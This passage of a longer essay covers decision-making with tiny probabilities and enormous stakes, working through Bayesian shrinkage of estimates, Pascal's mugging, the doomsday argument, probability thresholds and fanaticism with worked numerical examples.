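Holden Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to single estimates in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was answering people who accepted that their estimates were rough but argued that they could take an estimate at face value if it was as likely to be too low as too high.

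Karnofsky's simplest example comes from a beer-rating website that gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three real five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 real reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The imaginary reviews work like the imaginary trials in Laplace's rule of succession.

For cost-effectiveness, Karnofsky proposed bell curves for both the prior and the error. On a logarithmic scale, suppose the prior is centred on an ordinary project and has a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude. An estimate says that a new project is better by x orders of magnitude, with an error of e. The adjusted advantage is

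x × s²/(s² + e²)

If the prior has a spread of one order of magnitude and the estimate has an error of three, a claimed advantage of 10^10 shrinks to

10 × 1/(1 + 9) = 1 order of magnitude

If the estimate's error is three orders of magnitude, a project that seemed ten billion times better than an ordinary one is probably about ten times better. This is the median, and in expected value the project is about eight times better. The median advantage would be 100,000-fold if the error were one order of magnitude, and 100-million-fold if it were half an order.

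Independent evidence restores some of the lost credibility. If four separate analyses, each with an error of three orders of magnitude, all give 10^10, their average has an error of 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the adjusted advantage rises from 10 to about 1,200. This works only if the analyses don't share assumptions. Four analyses that use the same guess about space settlement provide little more evidence than one.

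In these examples, a larger claimed advantage still gives a larger adjusted one. With an error of three orders of magnitude, a claimed advantage of 10^20 shrinks to 100 and one of 10^30 shrinks to 1,000. But larger claims often have larger errors, because people reach them by multiplying a greater number of uncertain factors. Suppose each factor adds one order of magnitude to the claim and has an independent error of half an order. Ten factors then give a claimed advantage of 10^10 and an adjusted advantage of about 720, while thirty factors give 10^30 and about 3,400. The adjusted advantage stays below 10,000 however many factors the analyst multiplies.

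If errors grow faster than this, larger claims end up with lower adjusted values. Karnofsky's example uses an ordinary scale and a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. Someone estimates an action's value at X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000.

### Why the shape of the prior matters

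All these results depend on the prior being a bell curve. The table shows the results of combining four different priors with the claim of 10^10, which has an error of three orders of magnitude. The last prior is a Cauchy curve, which has a single peak like a bell curve but much heavier tails. The one used here puts half of all projects within a factor of ten of an ordinary project.

| Prior, on a logarithmic scale | Share of projects at least 10^10 times better than an ordinary one | Adjusted advantage |
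|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, spread of one order of magnitude | 1 in 10^23 | 10 |
| Bell curve, spread of two orders | 1 in 3.5 million | 1,200 |
| Bell curve, spread of three orders | 1 in 2,300 | 100,000 |
| Cauchy curve | 1 in 32 | About 10 million |

The difference is even greater for a claim of 10^20, which the narrowest bell curve reduces to 100 and the Cauchy curve reduces only to about 10^19.

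Few people would believe that one project in 32 is ten billion times better than an ordinary one, but a much smaller doubt about the bell curve is enough to change the result. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure that the spread is one order of magnitude and gives a 1% chance that the project belongs to an unusual group with a spread of five orders of magnitude. After the claim of 10^10, she should raise that chance to 16%, and if the project does belong to the group, it is probably about 20 million times better than an ordinary one. To reduce the claim to tenfold, she has to be nearly certain about the far tail of her prior, and she has no more data there than people who extrapolate from small wars to extinction.

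Toby Ord made a related objection in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He agreed that people should adjust estimates towards a prior, but thought a lognormal curve was wrong for extreme cases. Even health programmes don't fit one exactly, because some do harm and others save more money than they cost. Karnofsky had criticised people who allow for error by multiplying an estimate by an arbitrary figure such as 10%, and he saw the same mistake in Ord and colleagues' paper on flawed arguments. Ord replied that the paper's method was consistent with Bayesian probability but used a different prior.

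The spread of the prior matters even for ordinary charities. Another commenter, David Barry, started with a cost of roughly $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. A typical charity would then spend about $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95% of such charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, but only about $260 if they span one. Karnofsky said that he couldn't usefully state the right prior for charities and trusted his intuitions more than his formal framework. His argument is a good reason to distrust a rough estimate of 10^10, but it doesn't determine how far to reduce the estimate until someone justifies the tail of the prior.

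### Pascal's mugging

Without a strong enough prior, anyone can win an argument by naming a larger number. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, named after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness justifies betting on God. In it, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people unless you hand over five dollars. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The number in the threat has one more arrow (^) and is far larger still.

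Yudkowsky was worried about a standard way of setting priors, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of information needed to describe it. Twenty extra bits reduce the probability about a millionfold, but a very short description can specify an enormous number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability falls.

The problem doesn't require magic or such large numbers. Suppose a claim about a million lives has a one in a billion chance of being true, and each further millionfold increase in the number of lives makes the claim only a thousand times less likely:

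| Lives at stake | Probability | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^-9 | 0.001 |
| 10^12 | 10^-12 | 1 |
| 10^18 | 10^-15 | 1,000 |
| 10^24 | 10^-18 | 1 million |

As with the largest future populations, the larger claim has the higher expected value whenever its probability falls more slowly than 1/N. The probabilities of all possible values of N can't add up to more than one, so they can't exceed 1/N for every number, though they can for numbers that are easy to name, which are the ones a mugger would choose.

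*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a generous repayment for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times its contents. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents, Pascal sensibly answers that this is much less likely. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for the wallet, which is worth one happy day. The expected gain is nearly 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

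Pascal mistakenly gave the same probability to promises of every size, so the mugger only had to choose a large enough promise. People make the same mistake when they give "space settlement" a 1% chance and then apply that 1% to a future with 10^45 people, even though that future requires far more than settling space.

One reply is that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel out. Ord and colleagues used this kind of cancellation to dismiss the danger of dropping a pencil. Yudkowsky answers that nothing guarantees an exact balance, and that with stakes this large, even a tiny difference between the two probabilities would outweigh everything else. The threat is also evidence, however weak, about what the stranger will do.

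### One chance in N

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why the probability should fall at least as fast as the number of lives grows. In a comment on *Pascal's Mugging*, he proposed that situations in which many people get hurt should correlate little with what any random person claims they can cause.

In a world of a million people where one person decides what happens to everyone else, someone picked at random has a one in a million chance of being the decider. In any world, very few people can each have sole control over the fate of a million others. So before looking at any evidence about who you are, you should give yourself at most about a 1 in N chance of being able to decide the fate of N people.

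Multiplying the stakes by this probability gives N × 1/N = 1, so the size of the claim no longer matters, because a mugger who names a larger number reduces his credibility by the same factor. The expected number of lives at stake then depends on his evidence. If what he shows you is a thousand times more likely when his claim is true than when it is false, that number rises from one to a thousand.

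Yudkowsky called this rule a leverage penalty and objected to it in a 2013 essay, *Pascal's Muggle*. He imagines that the mugger promises to save 10^(10^100) lives, then tears open the sky and displays his control room. Someone who follows the rule strictly must still be sure that he is lying about the lives, because no human brain could take in enough evidence to overcome a prior of 1 in 10^(10^100). The rule could also block ordinary science. If a physicist discovered simple equations that fitted all the data but implied that our descendants could number 10^(10^100), we would have to reject the equations.

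The objection is much weaker for the numbers that appear in estimates of future population. Yudkowsky considers a future with 10^80 centuries of life that depends on the roughly 10^11 people who have lived so far. Allowing for some shared responsibility, he puts the prior probability of being one of those people at around 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence. A person's eyes send the brain about a million bits a second, so looking around a room is enough if almost nobody else in history has experiences like those of an early human. Newberry's 10^30 future lives would require about 63 bits.

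Yudkowsky also points out that a penalty of exactly 1 in N would lead a person to pay any mugger, even without evidence, because five dollars would still buy one expected life. He therefore combines it with the older penalty for complexity. He accepts this combination provisionally because he can't see a better alternative, though he is uneasy about someone who pays the mugger while remaining almost certain that the payment does nothing. If he ever saw strong evidence for something he had thought almost impossible, he would question whether his prior had been reasonable.

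*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends penalties for large stakes as the most promising way to justify refusing a mugger. It accepts that they don't remove every long-shot gamble, because the probability may not fall fast enough and new evidence can overcome the prior. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who relies on plausible facts instead of magic. He is a stranger in a pub who asks for a drink because everyday actions have a tiny chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. A 1-in-N penalty gives little reason to refuse him, because the only special position involved is being alive early in history, and there is plenty of evidence for that.

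### The doomsday argument

Evidence that someone lives early in history may also count against a large future. The 226 bits of evidence in Yudkowsky's example show that a person is an early human if the future is vast, but they don't show that the future is vast. Finding oneself among the first 10^11 people would be much less surprising in a smaller future.

This is the basis of the doomsday argument, which is unrelated to von Foerster's doomsday equation. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed it in the early 1980s, the philosopher John Leslie developed it, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published his own version in *Nature* in 1993. Suppose you number all humans in order of birth and treat yourself as a random draw from the list. There is a 95% chance that you are not in the first 5%. About 10^11 people have been born so far, so with 95% confidence the total is less than

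10^11/0.05 = 2 × 10^12

At 100 million births a year, humanity would reach that total in about 19,000 years. Gott applied similar reasoning to time. He assumed the species was 200,000 years old and calculated, with 95% confidence, that it would last between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more.

Carter and Leslie instead used Bayes' rule, which takes other evidence into account. If the total number of people is N, the chance of having any particular birth number is 1/N. Being roughly the 10^11th person is therefore a thousand times more likely if the total is 2 × 10^11 than if it is 2 × 10^14. Someone who had given the smaller total a 1% chance and the larger one 99% should now give the smaller one about 91%.

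The effect on the expected population is enormous. Because the argument divides the probability of each possible total by its size, large futures lose the advantage that made them dominate the sum. After the adjustment, the expected total is

1/(p₁/N₁ + p₂/N₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the original probabilities. With even odds on 2 × 10^11 people and 10^30 people, the expected total falls from 5 × 10^29 to 4 × 10^11. Before the adjustment, it depends almost entirely on the largest future, and afterwards on the smallest.

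A 95% bound is supposed to fail for the earliest one in twenty people, so early humans' wrong answers don't refute the argument, though they are many people's first objection to it. The hundredth human, for example, could have concluded that there would be at most 2,000 people.

A stronger objection is that nobody has shown why we should treat ourselves as random draws from all humans. The group could also include earlier species of *Homo*, intelligent aliens or digital minds, or it could include only people who have thought about the doomsday argument. Each choice gives a different bound. If digital minds don't belong in the group, the argument doesn't limit how many of them there will be, and they account for most of the largest published totals.

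People also usually know more than their place in a sequence. Gott's method would give a healthy 90-year-old an even chance of living another 90 years, which contradicts what is known about human ageing. Bayes' rule can include such knowledge, but then the answer depends on the prior. If someone has good evidence that extinction is extremely unlikely, the thousandfold shift in the example may not be enough to make extinction probable.

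The most direct reply is that one's own existence is evidence for a large population. If there will be a thousand times as many people, there are a thousand times as many chances to be one of them. This reasoning multiplies the probability of each future by N, which cancels the 1/N factor and restores the original odds. Bostrom has objected that if one theory of the universe implies a trillion times as many observers as another, the same reasoning would let a philosopher declare the first almost certainly true without any experiment.

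One can also reject both adjustments. Thomas treats human survival as an ordinary chance process, in which the 10^11th person exists whether the total is 2 × 10^11 or 10^30, so that person's existence doesn't favour either total. Philosophers haven't settled which approach is right. In the example with even odds, the choice changes the expected total by 18 orders of magnitude, so anyone who quotes 10^30 is also taking a side in this dispute.

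### When both options affect the future

Comparisons between options can be less extreme than the totals being compared. In *Why Charities Usually Don't Differ Astronomically in Expected Cost-Effectiveness* (2013), the essayist Brian Tomasik argues that enormous ratios between charities' cost-effectiveness usually come from counting the indirect effects of one charity and ignoring those of another.

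Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, for example, made $100 of asteroid research 12 million times better than $100 of mosquito nets, because it counted 300,000 future lives for the research but only lives saved now for the nets. But a child who survives malaria may become a scientist or a voter, and healthier countries may be more stable, so nets also affect the long-term future. If $100 of nets does even a thousandth as much for humanity's survival as $100 of asteroid research, it adds 300 expected future lives, and the ratio falls from 12 million to 1,000.

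Tomasik's argument would apply to most pairs of charities, because ideas, money and people move between causes. It doesn't establish that the right fraction is a thousandth, since nobody has measured how much mosquito nets affect the chance of extinction. The fraction could be a billionth, and saving lives now could raise the risk, for example by speeding up dangerous technology. The argument also doesn't change the figure of 300,000 lives. It lowers the ratio by crediting the nets with part of the value of the same enormous future, so the value of both options now depends on the population estimate.

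### Adding zeroes

Some critics of large numbers respond by making up equally extreme small ones. Scott Alexander objected to this in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a reply to the journalist Dylan Matthews. Matthews had discussed Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10^52 lives of 100 years each if people travel between solar systems and learn to run minds on computers. He asked whether a donation to research on AI risk might lower the chance of catastrophe by 10^-17 or by only 10^-66. The donation would save an expected 10^35 lives in the first case and a hundred-trillionth of a life in the second. Matthews argued that nobody can tell which is right.

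Alexander answered that the chance of a donation helping is probably not as low as 10^-66, because almost nothing anyone can describe is that unlikely. He invented a story in which a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb all strike a researcher just as he is about to switch on a dangerous AI, and the researcher has also won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events, along with an unlikely election result, and got a figure slightly higher than 10^-66. A probability of 10^-66 would therefore mean that a donation is less likely to help than this story is to come true.

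A rough calculation also makes such a number hard to defend. Suppose $100 billion of well-spent research would reduce the risk by one in a million, which is a pessimistic guess. If each dollar contributed equally, $1,000 would reduce the risk by 10^-14. Someone who says 10^-66 has to explain why their figure is 52 orders of magnitude smaller. Unlike a probability chosen to cancel the stakes, a leverage penalty at least comes with a reason, which people can examine, why large claims should be unlikely.

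But the effect of a donation is the difference between two probabilities, which can be far smaller than either one. A donation might have a one in a billion chance of preventing a catastrophe and nearly the same chance of causing one, perhaps by helping a dangerous project. If the two chances differ by 1%, the donation changes the probability of catastrophe by 10^-11, possibly upward. For the change to be as small as 10^-66, the two chances would have to differ by only one part in 10^57. Critics who doubt that anyone knows whether a donation helps or harms have a better argument than those who add zeroes to the probability, and they can make it without using a probability smaller than one in a billion.

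## Whether a probability can be too small to count

Some philosophers and regulators treat every probability below a fixed threshold as zero, however much is at stake, instead of penalising large claims. Anyone following this rule would ignore a mugger's promises and any future population that depends on a one in a trillion chance.

### The thresholds people have proposed

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities to solve a puzzle about a game of chance. In the game, which Kosonen (2022) describes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, someone flips a fair coin until it lands on heads and pays the player $2^n, where n is the number of flips. The player has a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected prize, making it infinite, yet few people would pay even $100 to play. Ignoring the smallest probabilities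 makes the expected prize finite.

| Author | Threshold | Expected prize above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1777 | 1 in 10,000 | $13 |
| Borel, for everyday human affairs | 1 in a million | $19 |
| Monton, 2019 | 1 in 2 quadrillion | $50 |

The French naturalist Buffon set his threshold for ignoring a probability at 1 in 10,000 because a 56-year-old man has about that chance of dying within a day and doesn't worry about it. The mathematician Émile Borel proposed much lower thresholds for events on the scale of the Earth or the universe.

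Regulators often treat a one in a million risk as small enough to accept. In 1977, the US Food and Drug Administration adopted it as the acceptable lifetime cancer risk from residues of animal drugs in food, after first proposing one in 100 million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one in a million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable. These thresholds are meant for harms that affect people independently. If 330 million people each run a one in a million lifetime risk of death, about 330 of them will die from it, spread over decades. A one in a million risk of human extinction means about 8,000 expected deaths, but the only possible outcomes are that everyone dies or nobody does. Regulators can accept the first kind of risk because the total harm is limited, and that reason doesn't apply to extinction.

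The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that life is too short for the least likely gambles to average out, so expected value can't be defended, as it often is, by saying that it gives the best average over many gambles. Someone who took a 1 in 2 quadrillion gamble every second for 80 years would have only about a 1 in 800,000 chance of ever winning. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so moral gambles do average out. This reply works for independent gambles, but bets on humanity filling the galaxy all win or lose together.

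Another philosopher, Nicholas Smith, argues that people can't calculate with unlimited precision, so a rule that lets them ignore impossible outcomes must also let them ignore nearly impossible ones. Wilkinson objects that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If people may ignore probabilities below some small number, then by the same reasoning they may ignore those below twice that number, then three times, and eventually all probabilities. Smith prefers a margin that varies with the decision, which avoids a fixed cut-off but no longer lets people ignore every long shot.

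### How to group the risks

Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would take the risk seriously when it is calculated per week (1 in 520,000) but ignore it when it is calculated per day (1 in 3.65 million). Yet the daily risks add up to about a 1% chance of disaster over a century.

Outcomes can be divided in the same way. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives the example of a 50% chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any reasonable threshold. Someone who considered each way separately would ignore them all and see no value in the 50% chance.

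At roughly one death per 100 million miles, a ten-mile drive carries a 1 in 10 million risk of death. A driver who ignores probabilities below one in a million would therefore have no reason to wear a seatbelt on short trips. The forum post *Strong longtermism is subject to worries about fanaticism* points out that the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100, and suggests judging seatbelt use as a general policy rather than trip by trip.

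Assessing small risks together is sensible for one driver, but it is harder for a government. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) studies rules that call for protective measures against catastrophes whose probability is above a threshold. Suppose a regulator's threshold is 1 in a million, and each of 1,000 pesticides has an independent 1 in 100 million chance of causing an ecological collapse. The regulator would allow each pesticide, but together they carry a 1 in 100,000 risk, ten times the threshold. Stefánsson notes that to avoid this, the regulator would have to assess all the chemicals that anyone might ever submit together.

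It is also unclear whose actions belong to a policy. In the earlier example, $100 billion of research reduced the risk of catastrophe by one in a million, so $1,000 reduced it by 10^-14. That is above Monton's threshold, but if the donor splits the money into a hundred gifts of $10, each gift's effect falls below it. Counting all donors together brings the effect back above the threshold, but the same method can put almost any long shot above it if enough people take it.

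According to a forum summary of her work on the far future, Kosonen thinks that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't undermine concern for future generations. Most published estimates of extinction risk this century are far above the thresholds for ignoring a probability. Ignoring tiny probabilities matters more for the largest population estimates, because it can exclude the digital minds and galactic settlements that make up nearly all of the total.

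### Repairing the rule

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting. A person ranks the possible outcomes of a choice from worst to best, sets aside a small slice of probability at each end, and calculates the expected value of the rest, using the extremes only to break ties. An outcome of ten happy years now counts no matter how finely someone divides it into versions, because the versions are next to each other in the ranking. But someone deciding about one second or one pesticide still leaves out the other seconds or pesticides.

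Tail discounting also makes tiny differences in probability decisive near the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, then a chance slightly below it of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance slightly above it of creating one. The rule still favors long shots just above the threshold, since for any certain benefit, an 11 in a million chance of a large enough prize is better. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring improbable states of the world makes people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Tail discounting has this effect below its threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, the rule treats a 1 in 2 million risk of human extinction, which means 4,000 expected deaths, the same as a 1 in 2 billion risk, which means four, except perhaps to break a tie.

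Kosonen finds a further difficulty in money pumps, which are series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Suppose a woman ignores probabilities below one in a million. She has a ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering her in a second draw, where she would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning a billion dollars. Her overall chance is 1 in 10 million, so she ignores it and pays 50 cents to swap the ticket for a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1,000. If she wins the $1,000, someone offers her entry to the second draw for that money plus another dollar. Her chance of winning the billion would now be 1 in 10,000, which is above her threshold, so she accepts. She is now in the second draw, as she would have been with her first ticket, but she is $1.50 poorer. If she doesn't win the $1,000, she has still lost the 50 cents. She could avoid this by planning ahead and refusing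 the second trade, but she would then be refusing an offer she should accept under her own rule.

Another repair would be a procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure either lets extreme long shots count again or produces circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

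### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem is not limited to thresholds. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Each later ticket gives ten times as many years as the one before and is 0.1% less likely to work. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

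The argument has three steps:

1. Each trade seems to be an improvement, because it multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the chance of getting it.
2. If each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first.
3. Yet the last ticket seems much worse, because it exchanges a certain year of life for almost certain death.

We have to reject one of these three steps. People who reject the first are "timid", in Beckstead and Thomas's terms, because at some point they refuse a tiny extra risk however large the prize. Those who reject the third are "reckless", because they would give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Those who reject the second deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

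Someone who ignores probabilities below a threshold is timid, but may accept many trades before refusing one. With a threshold of one in a million, she accepts 13,808 trades and refuses the next. By then she already has a 99.9999% chance of dying that night.

The best reply for the timid is that extra years eventually add almost nothing to the value of a life. Someone who thinks this can stop after a few trades without needing a threshold. A feeling that 10^13,809 years are better than 10^13,808 also doesn't deserve much trust. But it is harder to believe that saving more lives eventually adds almost nothing, since a person's life doesn't matter less because many others have been saved. A limit on total value also makes choices depend on distant events. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, people in a utopia believe that past generations lived equally well, although a conspiracy might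 have hidden a terrible past. If the official history is true, the world is already so close to the maximum value that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. On the timid view, it could therefore be better to choose a policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true, even though that theory is unlikely.

The reckless have problems too. If there is no limit on value, some version of Bernoulli's game is better than every prize it can pay, so a player who won any prize, however large, would prefer to give it back and play again. On weak further assumptions, the reckless must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite benefit.

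### The case for taking the long shot

Wilkinson accepts the reckless option, which he calls fanaticism, because he thinks the alternatives are worse. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on mosquito nets, which is certain to save one life, or on research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems wrong to him, but he distrusts such intuitions, partly because people often treat even a 1% risk as zero. He also offers arguments that don't assume expected value theory.

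In one argument, Wilkinson considers someone who refuses to give up a certain benefit for a one in a million chance of any prize. If she would give up a much smaller certain benefit for such a chance, her choice depends on the scale of the stakes. She might give up a thousandth of a life saved for certain to take a gamble, but refuse to give up one life saved for certain, even if the prize were also a thousand times larger. Wilkinson finds this arbitrary, because each life should count the same.

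If she would refuse to give up even the smallest certain benefit, she faces a different problem. Somewhere between one in a million and certainty, two probabilities must exist, as close together as anyone likes, for which no prize at the lower one is better than the tiniest prize at the higher one. Otherwise she could move from certainty to one in a million by a series of improvements, as in the devil's trades.

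Wilkinson also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism may have to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today. If past events can bring the world closer to a limit on value, they can change which gamble is better now, even though neither gamble affects the past. A person may even reject the long shot because she is uncertain about the past, while knowing that she would choose it whatever she learned.

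The most serious reply to such arguments is that the principles behind them can't all be true. One principle is that events that neither option affects shouldn't change how the two options rank. Another, called stochastic dominance, is that an option is at least as good as another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value. Kosonen argues that general versions of these principles contradict each other, so every theory must violate at least one, and doing so is no special fault. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, answers that the premises his argument needs can still be defended.

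### Not knowing which side of the line

Wilkinson may be right, but his examples give the probabilities. In practice, an estimate can be too uncertain to compare with a threshold or use in an expected value calculation. Suppose an analyst's median estimate of a risk is one in 10 million, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The estimate is below a threshold of one in a million, but there is a 16% chance that the correct figure is above it. The mean, which is the analyst's actual probability of the disaster, is 1.4 in a million, so the risk is above the threshold and counts.

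Morris reports an argument for extreme caution in such cases. If forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a thousandfold difference, then governments should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%. For a risk of human extinction, this would raise the expected deaths from 80 to 80,000. Morris attributes the argument to some advocates of precaution and cites Stefánsson, but Stefánsson's paper doesn't contain these figures or discuss how precisely people can forecast. Stefánsson examines whether precautionary rules are consistent, and his results count against several of them.

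Stefánsson gives the example of a rule that ignores any increase in risk below one in a million but forbids larger ones. A government could accept twenty projects in turn, each of which adds one in 10 million to the risk of catastrophe and brings a benefit that makes up for it. Each step is an improvement, but the total increase is two in a million, so under the rule the government should have stayed where it started.

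The argument Morris reports is right that an unreliable forecast can hide a larger risk, but it goes too far by treating every forecast as the worst case. If 1% of the 0.000001% forecasts should have been 0.001% and the rest were correct, the average risk would be

0.99 × 10^-8 + 0.01 × 10^-5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-7

This is 11 times the forecast, not a thousand times. A commenter on Morris's post thought people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than the reverse, because they rarely think about such small numbers. That may be true of quick guesses, but the Boeing battery and the Space Shuttle show that official calculations can produce probabilities that are too low. The size of the correction should depend on how the forecast was made.

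The precautionary rule would also be hard to limit. If forecasters can't tell 10^-8 from 10^-11 either, the same reasoning raises the smaller figure to 10^-8 and then to 10^-5. Eventually the rule assigns every imaginable danger the same probability, and a government can't tell which to prevent first.

### Setting a number aside

The opposite response is to leave unreliable figures out of decisions. A probability that nobody can check may reflect little more than its author's outlook, and multiplying it by an enormous population gives that guess great influence over the decision. A government that ignores the figure can at least base its decision on evidence that others can examine.

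This is a good reason to disregard an estimate, but it doesn't make the probability zero. When investigators rejected Boeing's estimate of one battery failure in 10 million flight hours, they turned to other evidence rather than concluding that the batteries would never fail. Someone who rejects an estimate should return to the probability she would have given without it, as with a flawed safety report.

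Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. A reader gives its method only a 10% chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at one in a million. Her overall probability is

0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.000001 ≈ 1 in 10,000

Strong distrust has lowered the figure by one order of magnitude. To reach zero, she would have to be certain both that the report is worthless and that the catastrophe is impossible.

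Stefánsson takes a similar view of judgments made with little scientific knowledge. A government considering whether to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight may have no reliable estimate of the probability of an unforeseen disaster. It may still have evidence that the project would reduce the risk from global warming, and reasons to think such a new technology could go wrong. He argues that such judgments deserve less weight than well-tested probabilities, but that giving them no weight would be unreasonable.

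The fact that a probability isn't zero doesn't justify keeping the original estimate. If changing the probability by a few orders of magnitude would change a decision, and nobody can estimate it more precisely than that, the estimate isn't enough to make the decision.

An organisation with limited time may still have to leave many remote dangers unexamined. It should record them as unassessed, because readers could mistake a zero in a risk table for a finding that there is no danger. Entering zero for a thousand independent one-in-a-million risks would leave out a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000.
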